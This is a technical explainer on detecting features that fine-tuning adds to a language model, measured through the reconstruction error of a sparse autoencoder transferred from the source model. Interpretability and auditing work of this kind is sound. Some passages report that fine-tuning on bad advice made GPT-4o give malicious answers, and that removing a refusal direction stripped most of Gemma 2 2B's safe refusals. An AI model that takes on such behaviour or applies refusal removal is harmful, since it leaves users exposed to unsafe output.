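# Detecting features of a fine-tuned model that a dictionary transferred from its source model misses

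## What is left over when a dictionary is moved to another model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called its dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents a feature that a person can name. Researchers often train an SAE on a source model and then apply it unchanged to a target model, which is the source model after fine-tuning, for example to act as a chat assistant or to write insecure code. The transferred dictionary usually reconstructs most of the target's activity, but the part it misses may contain features that fine-tuning introduced. Finding these features is part of model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

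### The dictionary and its error

For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector x. The individual numbers mean little on their own. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or the speaker being sarcastic. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that x is roughly a sum of a few such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This assumption does not always hold. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) mentions circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models that take up more than one dimension.

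An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero result by its corresponding column of W_dec, then adds these columns and a fixed offset to produce the reconstruction x̂. A latent is an activation value fᵢ together with its decoder direction dᵢ, and there are far more latents than entries in x. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the language model is supposed to represent. A latent can match a feature closely, loosely or not at all.

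Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second counts the non-zero latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold θᵢ and outputs zero below it. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values at each token, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

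Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU, is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error that would result from always predicting the average activation; an FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean. The reconstruction error itself is a vector,

e = x − x̂

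and it has a direction as well as a size, which is why anyone can hope to find features in it.

In practice, a dictionary always leaves some reconstruction error, even on its source model. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Qwen-2.5-7B. With 50 latents active per token, it explained about 72% of the variance on general web text, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.28 before any fine-tuning. The quantity of interest after fine-tuning is therefore the excess error, the part of the fine-tuned model's error that the source model does not have on the same text.

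### Why people reuse a dictionary

Training SAEs takes a lot of computation and storage. For the first Gemma Scope collection, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on between 4 and 16 billion tokens each. They used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Few groups could repeat that for one fine-tuned model, let alone for every new one.

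Continuing to train the old SAE on the new model takes less compute than training a new one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. With 5 million tokens, they got reconstructions about as good as those of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. McDougall and colleagues likewise started their SAEs for instruction-tuned models from the ones they already had. If adaptation takes so little compute, saving compute is not enough reason to leave the dictionary unchanged.

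The labels are a better reason to transfer a dictionary. A direction is of little use until somebody works out what it represents. The usual method is to show a language model passages in which the latent is active, mark the tokens that activate it, and ask for a short description; *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces a prompt of this kind. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model wrote the descriptions, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Labels have therefore become cheap to produce too, though not to check, and an adapted SAE may need new ones. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the latents of their adapted SAE were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

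A shared dictionary also makes models easier to compare. If each model has its own dictionary, a difference between two sets of latents may come from the models or from chance differences between the dictionaries' training runs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore applies the base model's SAE to every aligned version, so that one latent can be followed across all of them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that with a frozen SAE, any change in the latents' outputs reflects a change in the model. That is correct, but a model can also change in ways that don't affect any latent's output.

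### How a transferred dictionary misses a change

For example, suppose a source model has an activation vector x with three entries, and its dictionary has two latents with decoder directions e1 = (1, 0, 0) and e2 = (0, 1, 0). The encoder copies the first two entries of x, the biases are zero, and each latent has a threshold of 1.5.

**The direction is absent.** Fine-tuning gives the target model a new feature whose direction is the unit vector u = (0.8, 0, 0.6). On some token the feature is active at strength 5, so the activation is 5u = (4, 0, 3). The encoder outputs 4 for e1 and 0 for e2, so the reconstruction is (4, 0, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 3). The activation has squared norm 25 and the error has squared norm 9, so 36% of the squared norm is missing.

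The other 64% appears as activation of e1, which is now active at 4 on text unrelated to e1's own feature. An analyst who trusts the old label will conclude that fine-tuning strengthened that feature.

A second dictionary trained on the error learns the direction (0, 0, 1) rather than u. The cosine between the two is only 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In this set-up the cosine is always the square root of the share of u's squared norm that the old dictionary misses, so the better the old dictionary covers a new feature, the less the leftover resembles it. For example, if the old dictionary had held a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to u, less than 10% of the squared norm would be left over, and the direction learned from it would have a cosine of about 0.31 with u. One can recover u by adding back the part that e1 absorbed, since 4e1 + 3(0, 0, 1) = 5u, but only after noticing that the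 two latents are active together for a single reason.

Real dictionaries have more latents relative to the size of the activations than this one does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the model's activations have 1,152 entries, while the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3 have at least 16,000 latents. That many directions will normally span the whole space, so almost nothing would be left over if enough of them were active. The sparsity rule prevents this, because these SAEs aim for between 10 and 150 active latents per token. In practice, a new direction is "absent" when no small group of latents adds up to it, though several old latents near it will usually capture part of it.

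A feature missing from the dictionary may also have been in the model before fine-tuning. Koriagin and colleagues use the term "feature blindness" for an SAE's lack of features that were rare in its training text. On the same Qwen model, their SAE explained about 72% of the variance on general text but 45.5% on Russian text. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that instruction tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. They suggested this to explain why their transferred SAEs looked worse by FVU than by their effect on the model's predictions.

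**The dictionary has the direction, but its latent does not fire.** Say the source model's activation on some token is (1.6, 0, 0), and fine-tuning lowers it to (1.4, 0, 0). The activation changes by only 0.2, but the latent drops from 1.6 to 0 because 1.4 is under its threshold, and the error rises from zero to (1.4, 0, 0). A TopK SAE has no thresholds, but a latent can still drop out of the top k when others exceed it. In both cases the error points along a direction the dictionary already holds, e1, and a second dictionary trained on the error would relearn e1, which would then look like a new feature. Encoders also make such mistakes on their own source model. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed, chose the active latents with a slower search at run time, and explained more of the variance.

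**The coordinates have shifted or rescaled.** Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant (0, 0, 1) to every activation. Every token in every text then has an error of (0, 0, 1). The new feature u left an error in the same direction, so the two cases differ only in when the error appears. Rescaling causes errors through the dictionary's thresholds. If the target model halves all its activations, (0, 4, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0), which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly, but (0, 2, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), which disappears from the reconstruction.

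Rotations are harder to picture, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which compares models trained on synthetic text with models trained on real text, handles them with a simplified, linear autoencoder. This one reconstructs x as Px, where P projects onto a fixed number of orthogonal directions. Let P₀ be the best projection for the source model, P₁ the best for the target, and Σ the covariance matrix of the target's activations after subtracting their mean. Keeping P₀ then costs an extra squared error of

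tr(P₁Σ) − tr(P₀Σ)

which is never negative, because P₁ is by definition the best choice for the target. The cost grows as the subspace that carries most of the variance turns away from the old one, and it requires no new feature at all. Adapting the SAE removes it. But information that used to sit in one coordinate may by then be spread over many, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the old feature still has a latent of its own.

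Kissane and colleagues found large changes of this general sort. Their transferred SAEs failed badly on tokens with unusually large activations, mostly the marker that opens a text and, in Mistral, line breaks. These made up less than 1% of tokens but inflated the average error. Transfer failed entirely on the first Gemma 2B model, whose base and chat versions had weights that differed far more than usual. Where the change of coordinates is simple, a map may undo it. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes using only an affine map (a matrix and an offset).

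**An old feature is active in new contexts.** Let e2 stand for sarcasm. On a plain medical question, the source model's activation is (0, 0, 0), while the target's, after training on bad advice, is (0, 3, 0). The dictionary reconstructs this activation exactly, so the error is zero. Analyzing the error therefore cannot reveal the change, which may be harmful. Comparing the two models' latents on the same question reveals it.

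In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text, and applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. One of the highest-ranked latents is active in ordinary text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. The procedure did not use the reconstruction error, and the ranking could find only directions already in the dictionary. The OpenAI team warns that longer fine-tuning than theirs may require other tools.

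Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that instruction tuning works mainly by changing when and how strongly existing features activate. They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents of the base model's SAE that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and used them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Latents picked in the same way from the base model's activations were much less effective, and the two sets shared only 5 latents. So existing directions, when activated differently, can carry a behaviour that the base model lacks. However, the approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the measured refusal direction, so it misses about three quarters of that direction's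 squared length. The rest might come from other existing latents or from a direction that the dictionary does not have.

There are two main ways to find such directions. One is to use a residual dictionary, a small second SAE trained to reproduce the error e that the transferred dictionary leaves on the target. Its latents have no labels, and *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which uses a residual dictionary in its audits, requires a new explanation and a held-out check for each latent. The other way is to use a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models, with shared latent activations and a separate decoder vector for each model. A latent whose decoder vector is close to zero for the source is a candidate for a new feature.

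## Measuring the extra error and knowing what it hides

A transferred dictionary may do badly on a chat model because its training text contained no conversations. It would make those errors even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, so before searching for new features, an analyst has to separate them from the errors that fine-tuning caused.

### The four-way comparison

The usual way to do this takes four measurements of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

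| Model | Text | Dictionary trained on | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source-type text, such as web pages | Source | (starting point) |
| Source | Chat | Source | The effect of unfamiliar text |
| Target | Chat | Source | The excess error |
| Target | Chat | Target | What a dictionary made for the target would recover |

The second and third rows must use the same tokens. The difference between them is the excess error as a single number:

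excess FVU = FVU(target, chat text) − FVU(source, chat text)

It pays to keep the result for every token. Let e_S(t) and e_T(t) be the errors that the dictionary leaves on the source and the target at token t, and let V_S and V_T be the variances of the two models' activations over the whole text. Then

δ(t) = ‖e_T(t)‖² / V_T − ‖e_S(t)‖² / V_S

and the mean of δ(t) over all tokens is exactly the excess FVU.

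This mean can mislead in several ways. The formula divides each error by its own model's variance, so fine-tuning that increases the variance along directions the dictionary handles well will lower the FVU, even if the errors have grown. Dividing both errors by V_S shows whether this has happened. A shift of the average activation has the opposite effect. FVU compares the dictionary with a guess of the target's own mean, while the dictionary's fixed offset comes from the source, so if fine-tuning adds a constant vector to every activation, the guess adapts and the dictionary does not. The squared error splits exactly into two parts,

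mean of ‖e‖² = ‖ē‖² + mean of ‖e − ē‖²

where ē is the average error vector. If the first part accounts for most of the increase, the target's activations have mostly moved by a constant, and the excess error contains few candidates for new features.

δ(t) also compares only the sizes of the errors. Suppose the two variances are equal, the source's error at some token is (0, 0, 3) and the target's is (0, 3, 0). Then δ(t) is zero, although the two errors are perpendicular. The squared length of their difference, ‖e_T − e_S‖², is 18 and reveals the replacement. And since old latents absorb part of any new feature that lies near them, the excess error understates how much is new.

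Chat template tokens need separate treatment because the source model may never have been trained on the markers that separate the speakers' turns. Its activations at those tokens can therefore be unusual, and the dictionary's error on them can be large. The excess error there is then too small, or even negative.

The last row needs a dictionary trained on the target, though the transferred one is a usable substitute after a few million tokens of further training. This row compares the excess error with the error that the target's own dictionary leaves. If the transferred dictionary has an FVU of 0.28 and the target's own has 0.27, almost everything the transferred one misses is hard for any dictionary of that size to capture. Running the target on source-type text can also help identify the cause of the excess error. If the excess is as large on web pages as on chats, fine-tuning has probably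 changed something general, such as the scale of the activations. If it appears only on chats, chat-specific features are a more likely cause.

### Results on chat models

The earliest results date from 2024, when Kissane and colleagues tested transfer on three pairs of base and chat models. They mainly used splicing, which replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model then predicts the next token. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's dictionary did almost as well in the chat model as one trained there, although it needed more active latents on Mistral. It failed on the first Gemma 2B. These comparisons left out tokens with outlier norms, which made up 0.05% to 0.22% of the text, depending on the model. The researchers also had Mistral's chat version answer about 50 instructions and tested the dictionaries on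 its answers. Both the base and the chat dictionary reconstructed these less well than ordinary text, probably because both were trained on the same general text collection and the answers were unlike it.

Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of text and model separately. They trained TopK dictionaries on the base versions of six models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained three dictionaries per model, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of pre-training text. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chat models.

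If the paper's percentages are points of FVU, moving from web text to chat text raised the error by about 5 points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. Dictionaries trained on the chat models had about 9 points less error than the transferred ones. For illustration, if a dictionary has an FVU of 0.20 on the base model with web text, it would have roughly 0.25 on the base model with chat text and 0.275 on the chat model with chat text. A dictionary trained on the chat model would have about 0.185. About two thirds of the rise from 0.20 to 0.275 comes from the text, so comparing only those two numbers would make fine-tuning appear to cause three times as much error as it did.

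The 9 points overstate the effect of fine-tuning for the same reason. The chat dictionaries learned from the chat model's activations on chat text, so both the model and the text gave them an advantage. Training another dictionary on the base model's activations over chat text and applying it to the chat model would separate the two effects, but Galichin and colleagues did not do this. They also trained the chat dictionaries on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what the base dictionaries received, so the lowest achievable error is probably below what the chat dictionaries reached.

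A lower FVU doesn't make a dictionary more useful, either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than those for the base model, but the base model's dictionaries were far better at the paper's task of detecting machine-written text.

### Whether old features account for the change

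Galichin and colleagues interpret the small rise as a sign that chat models mostly reuse the base model's features. The rise could also be small because the two models' activations hardly differ, in which case any dictionary would transfer. To address this, they ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This left about 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on depth (medians across the models). They then computed two ratios on these tokens.

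The explained ratio compares the dictionary's error on the chat model with the distance between the two models' activations:

ER = mean of ‖x_T − x̂_T‖² / mean of ‖x_T − x_S‖²

It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio, which is the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, they share about 18 at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5. So on these tokens the chat model activates a considerably different set of old latents, which together reconstruct a good part of what has changed.

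However, the explained ratio is easy to pass. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the squared distance is 2(1 − c) times the squared length, so the selection guarantees a squared distance of at least 20% of the squared length. A ratio of 0.7 leaves 14% of the squared length unexplained at a cosine of 0.9, and 56% at a cosine of 0.6. The ratio also doesn't show how much of this unexplained part the dictionary would have missed on the base model anyway.

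The intersection ratio has a similar weakness, because a low overlap can also mean that the dictionary represents the chat activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but dismiss it because FVU rose so little overall. However, that rise is averaged over all tokens, while the overlap is measured on the tokens that changed most. If an excess error of 0.025 fell entirely on 15% of the tokens, the excess on those tokens would average about 0.17. Noise alone should also cause some turnover, because latents near the cut-off drop in and out when an activation changes slightly. Adding random noise to the base activations and measuring the overlap again would show how much.

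Their refusal experiment is better evidence because it tests behaviour, and it shows that existing directions are enough to push refusal both ways. Removing the 64-latent approximation of Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction eliminated most of the chat model's refusals. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for an approximation built from the latents that respond to harmful requests in the base model.

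Fine-tuning may still have added something else. The approximation's cosine with the measured direction is 0.51, well above the 0.17 or so that 64 random directions would reach by chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. But the approximation still misses most of the direction's squared length, and the missing part could be in several places.

Some of the missing part probably lies in other old latents. The cosine was 0.30 with 8 latents, 0.44 with 32 and 0.51 with 64, so the fit was still improving when the experiment stopped. Some of it may have little to do with refusal. The measured direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, so it includes every difference between the two sets, such as their topics. Removing the approximation weakened refusal about as much as removing the measured direction did, which fits this explanation. The base model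 may also have already had the missing part, but the dictionary never learned it. Galichin and colleagues mention earlier work by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, in which dictionaries trained on base models with chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions. The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning created a new direction.

One can narrow this down without training anything. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so the refusal direction r splits exactly into two parts:

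r = (difference between the average reconstructions) + (difference between the average errors)

where both differences are between harmful and harmless instructions. The second term is the part of refusal that the dictionary misses. If it is large in the chat model and small in the base model on the same instructions, it is a good candidate for something new. Galichin and colleagues report how well selected latents fit the direction, but not this split. The paper's abstract describes fine-tuning as recombining existing concepts rather than learning new ones, while its conclusion calls feature drift a "not exhaustive" account. A cosine of 0.51 is compatible with both statements, but it supports only the weaker one.

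### The Qwen exception and dominant directions

In the two Qwen2.5 models, unlike the other four, FVU barely rose at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pre-training text, which would have left less for chat training to change. That is plausible, but there is a more ordinary explanation to rule out first.

Many language models produce massive activations: extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, at a few tokens. These can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this does to FVU. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

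FVU = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the total FVU is about (1 − w) times the error outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The total FVU therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. If fine-tuning had raised that 33% to 43%, the total FVU would have grown by only about 0.0001.

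Galichin and colleagues excluded the markers that open and close a text, but this does not always stop one direction from dominating the variance. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. The flat Qwen result may therefore be an artifact of the metric.

However, the dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues trained on the same Qwen model had an FVU of about 0.28. That would be impossible if one well-reconstructed direction held 99.7% of the variance. The layer and the preprocessing evidently matter a lot, and Galichin and colleagues don't report the dominant direction's share of the variance in their data.

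Removing the dominant direction from both the activations and the errors before computing FVU would show whether that direction distorts the result. Dropping tokens by norm instead of by position may also work. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Qwen models, Delisle and Tan dropped the roughly 0.8% of activations with the most extreme norms. The FVU outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total FVU before they did this, and nearly equal to it afterwards. The correction matters less for some other collections. The median ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, and the two FVUs were already close in the first Gemma Scope.

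Fine-tuning can also change the dominant direction's share of the variance. If that share falls from 97% to 95%, the total FVU rises by two thirds, even though the dictionary reconstructs the other directions no worse than before. An analyst comparing two models should therefore report both w and the FVU outside the dominant direction for each.

### Other kinds of fine-tuning

*Task training.* *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from an AI safety course, tested models tuned for a single task. The base model's dictionary had an FVU of 0.32 on the base model and 0.42 on a Mistral-7B trained on mathematics. Splicing in the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the tuned model, so the extra error hardly affected the predictions. However, the test text was the dictionary's training text, where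 a feature for algebra would seldom be active, so the result is little evidence of what the model does when it solves equations.

For a Gemma 2B fine-tuned for chat and then on Python code, FVU rose from 0.03 to 11.27, and the loss from splicing rose from 0.51 to 4.21. Even here, the failure varied across latents. The project sampled 1,000 ordinary latents and correlated each one's activations in the base model with those in the tuned model. The average correlation was only 0.39, compared with 0.96 on Mistral. About 10% of the Gemma latents were above 0.8, though the authors warn that this could be noise.

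The two base models also show why FVU is a poor way to compare dictionaries across models. Gemma's dictionary explained 97% of the variance and Mistral's only 68%, but splicing did over three times as much damage in Gemma. A dominant direction is one possible reason, although the project had already filtered out the tokens with the largest norms.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, training seems to barely change the activations but changes the latents a lot. The study trained Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. In every case, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96. For the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 latents, the latents' cosine similarity after training on logical inference was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer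 22. Training on just 50 examples of tool calling lowered the latents' cosine similarity to 0.873 at layer 22.

These numbers have two possible explanations. The activations may have changed a lot despite their cosine of 0.96, if most of each activation is a component that the two models share. If the shared component makes up nine tenths of the squared length, for example, the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.6, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Alternatively, a small change may have switched many latents on or off because they were near their thresholds, without altering much of what the model represents. The study reports neither FVU nor a noise baseline, so its results can't show which explanation is right. One could obtain a baseline by adding to each original activation a random vector as long as the change that fine-tuning made at that token, then recomputing the latents' cosine.

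In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems. FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, but the overlap between the active latents before and after training was 0.716, which they describe as about 28% turnover. If the overlap was measured token by token, with 32 latents active each time, about 5 of the 32 would differ.

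The small rise is not good evidence that a source dictionary transfers well after reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations pooled from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so it could already have had latents for features that emerged during reinforcement learning. The dictionary also failed to capture more than half of the variance even before reinforcement learning, so many features could have gone undetected. They also measured drift only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution.

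The change in the latents explains much of the change in behaviour. When Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%; the trained model reached 17.5%. Most of the gain was in formatting. The share of answers in the right format rose from 9% to 60%, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 33%. Such a change shows up in the latents and need not change the error.

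*Image models.* Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to classify photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that, with a dictionary from the original model, FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than guessing the average activation, and the overlap between active latents fell to 0.19. A shift in that average may account for part of the failure, but the paper does not separate this effect from other causes.

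Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with a penalty that kept each activation close to its original value. FVU was 0.23, almost the same as before fine-tuning, but the overlap was only 0.67, so a stable FVU doesn't prove that the same features are active. When they averaged the weights of the original and the ordinary fine-tuned model, they got intermediate values, with an FVU of 0.65 and an overlap of 0.43.

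How well a transferred dictionary works can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words over many steps rather than from left to right. At five layers, from layer 1 to layer 23, the base model's dictionaries worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on it. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's dictionaries raised the loss much more, especially while the model was answering instructions.

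Du and colleagues also found the largest changes near the output. The biggest change in any latent's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. In Gemma 3 1B, the latents changed most at layer 22 of 26. Galichin and colleagues tested no dictionaries deeper than about three quarters of the way through a model, and in Gemma 2 2B the deepest was at layer 17 of 26. Their estimate of 2 or 3 points therefore doesn't cover the last layers, where transfer may well be worse.

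### How averages hide rare features

All of these FVU figures are averages over many tokens, and a feature can be important without being common. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature that is active on 1 token in 10,000. On those tokens it holds 30% of the variance, and the dictionary misses it completely. If the tokens are otherwise typical, the feature adds

0.0001 × 0.30 = 0.00003

to the FVU. That is about a thousandth of the excess error in the chat models. An excess error of 0.025 has room for more than 800 features of this kind, and the average would not reveal a single one of them.

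Averaging over more text is an inefficient way to detect a rare missing feature. Assume that δ(t), the excess error at a single token, has a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a rise of 0.00003 in its mean at three standard errors takes (3 × 0.05 / 0.00003)² = 25 million tokens, and the result would not show where the rise came from. At a token where the feature is active, however, δ(t) rises by 0.30, or six standard deviations. A sample of one million tokens would contain about 100 such tokens, most of them near the top of a list sorted by δ(t).

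Real errors have more extreme values than this calculation assumes. Tokens with outlier norms and template markers will often fill the top of the list, so they are best ranked separately. The remaining list is short enough for a person to read each passage in context and look for something the passages have in common.

Grouping the tokens by context helps in a similar way. Say the new feature is active only in requests for medical advice, which make up 1% of the text. Within that group it is active on 1 token in 100, so it adds 0.003 to the group's FVU, a hundred times its effect on the overall figure. The groups can be topics, languages, speakers or positions in the reply. Language alone can make a large difference, as it did for the Qwen dictionary on Russian text. That gap existed before any fine-tuning, so each group still needs a comparison of source and target on the same tokens.

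For each layer and each group, an analyst should therefore report the median and highest percentiles of δ(t) as well as its mean. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance, as in the Mistral model trained on mathematics. To find tokens where a small error has a large effect, the analyst can splice in the reconstruction at one token at a time and record how the model's predictions change.

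No breakdown can find a feature that is never active in the test text. Ordinary chats are a reasonable start for a general assistant, but they may contain nothing that triggers a narrow or hidden behaviour. The text should also include the tasks the target was trained on, prompts related to any suspected behaviour, and replies the target wrote. Running the source model on the same replies keeps the comparison fair, even though the source model would not have written them.

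A high δ(t) shows only where to look. Determining whether the dictionary lacks a direction or one of its latents failed to activate requires examining the error vectors.

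## Working out what the error is made of

A dictionary leaves errors even on its own source model, so an error vector from the fine-tuned model is not evidence of a new feature. It may instead come from an older feature that the dictionary never learned, an encoder mistake or a shift of coordinates. The error depends on the activation differently in each case, so a regression can partly separate these causes.

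### The linear and the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They fitted a matrix B and an offset c by least squares, so that Bx + c comes as close as possible to the error e on average. This splits every error vector in two:

e = (Bx + c) + n

The term in brackets is the linear error, and the remainder n is the nonlinear error. R² is the share of the error's variance that the linear term predicts on tokens outside the fit. The variance that neither the dictionary nor the linear map explains is

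FVU_nonlinear = mean of ‖x − (x̂ + Bx + c)‖² / V

where V is the variance of the activations. For example, if a dictionary has an FVU of 0.28, its average error is zero and R² is 50%, then linear and nonlinear error each make up 0.14 of the variance.

The three-entry example from earlier shows why the split is useful. The new feature there left the error (0, 0, 3), which a matrix that copies the third entry of x predicts perfectly. A linear map can do much worse on an encoder mistake. Suppose the first entry of x is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often and its latent has a threshold of 1.5. The errors are then 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the best straight line through these four points predicts only about 7% of the variance in the errors.

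Engels and colleagues used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from general text. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. Dictionaries with more latents, or with more latents active per token, had less predictable errors.

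The squared length of the error was even easier to predict from x, with an R² of 70% to 95%. This is expected if errors are mostly sums of features. Suppose an error consists of two features with perpendicular unit directions y₁ and y₂, whose strengths are 3 and 4 whenever they are active. Its squared length is 9 if only the first is active, 16 if only the second is, and 25 if both are. If everything else in x is perpendicular to both directions, the dot product of x with 3y₁ + 4y₂ exactly equals this squared length. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the prediction less exact. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did clearly worse than the full activation.

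### Why unlearned features should be in the linear part

Engels and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. An activation is a sum of n features plus a dense remainder that no small set of directions can represent:

x = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

A dictionary that has learned only the m most common features leaves the error

e = (wₘ₊₁yₘ₊₁ + … + wₙyₙ) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

where Introduced(x) is the error it makes on the features it did learn. The unlearned features are still present in x. If their directions are roughly perpendicular to those of the learned features, a matrix can pick them out. Introduced(x) depends on which latents cross their thresholds, so a matrix should mostly fail to predict it.

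The best evidence for this account comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed about constant. The larger dictionaries had learned more features, so those features had probably been in the linear error of the smaller ones. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, so the two kinds of error are less clearly separated there.

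Engels and colleagues got similar results in a simulation. They treated a dictionary's reconstructions as activations, since the features in them are known exactly. They then deleted some of the latents and added noise either to the inputs, to imitate Dense(x), or to the outputs, to imitate Introduced(x). The estimate of Introduced(x) had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. But when they built activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise, so it relies on some structure in real dictionaries that nobody has fully described.

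They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The FVU was about 0.54 for the linear error and about 0.59 for the nonlinear error. A language model wrote a description of each of 1,000 latents per SAE, then used it to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the linear error.

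Both gaps are small and come from one layer of one model. The second SAE still explained about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that part contains structure too. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's next-token predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part, so the nonlinear error also affects the predictions. Unlearned features are therefore more likely to be found in the linear error, but the nonlinear error may contain some too.

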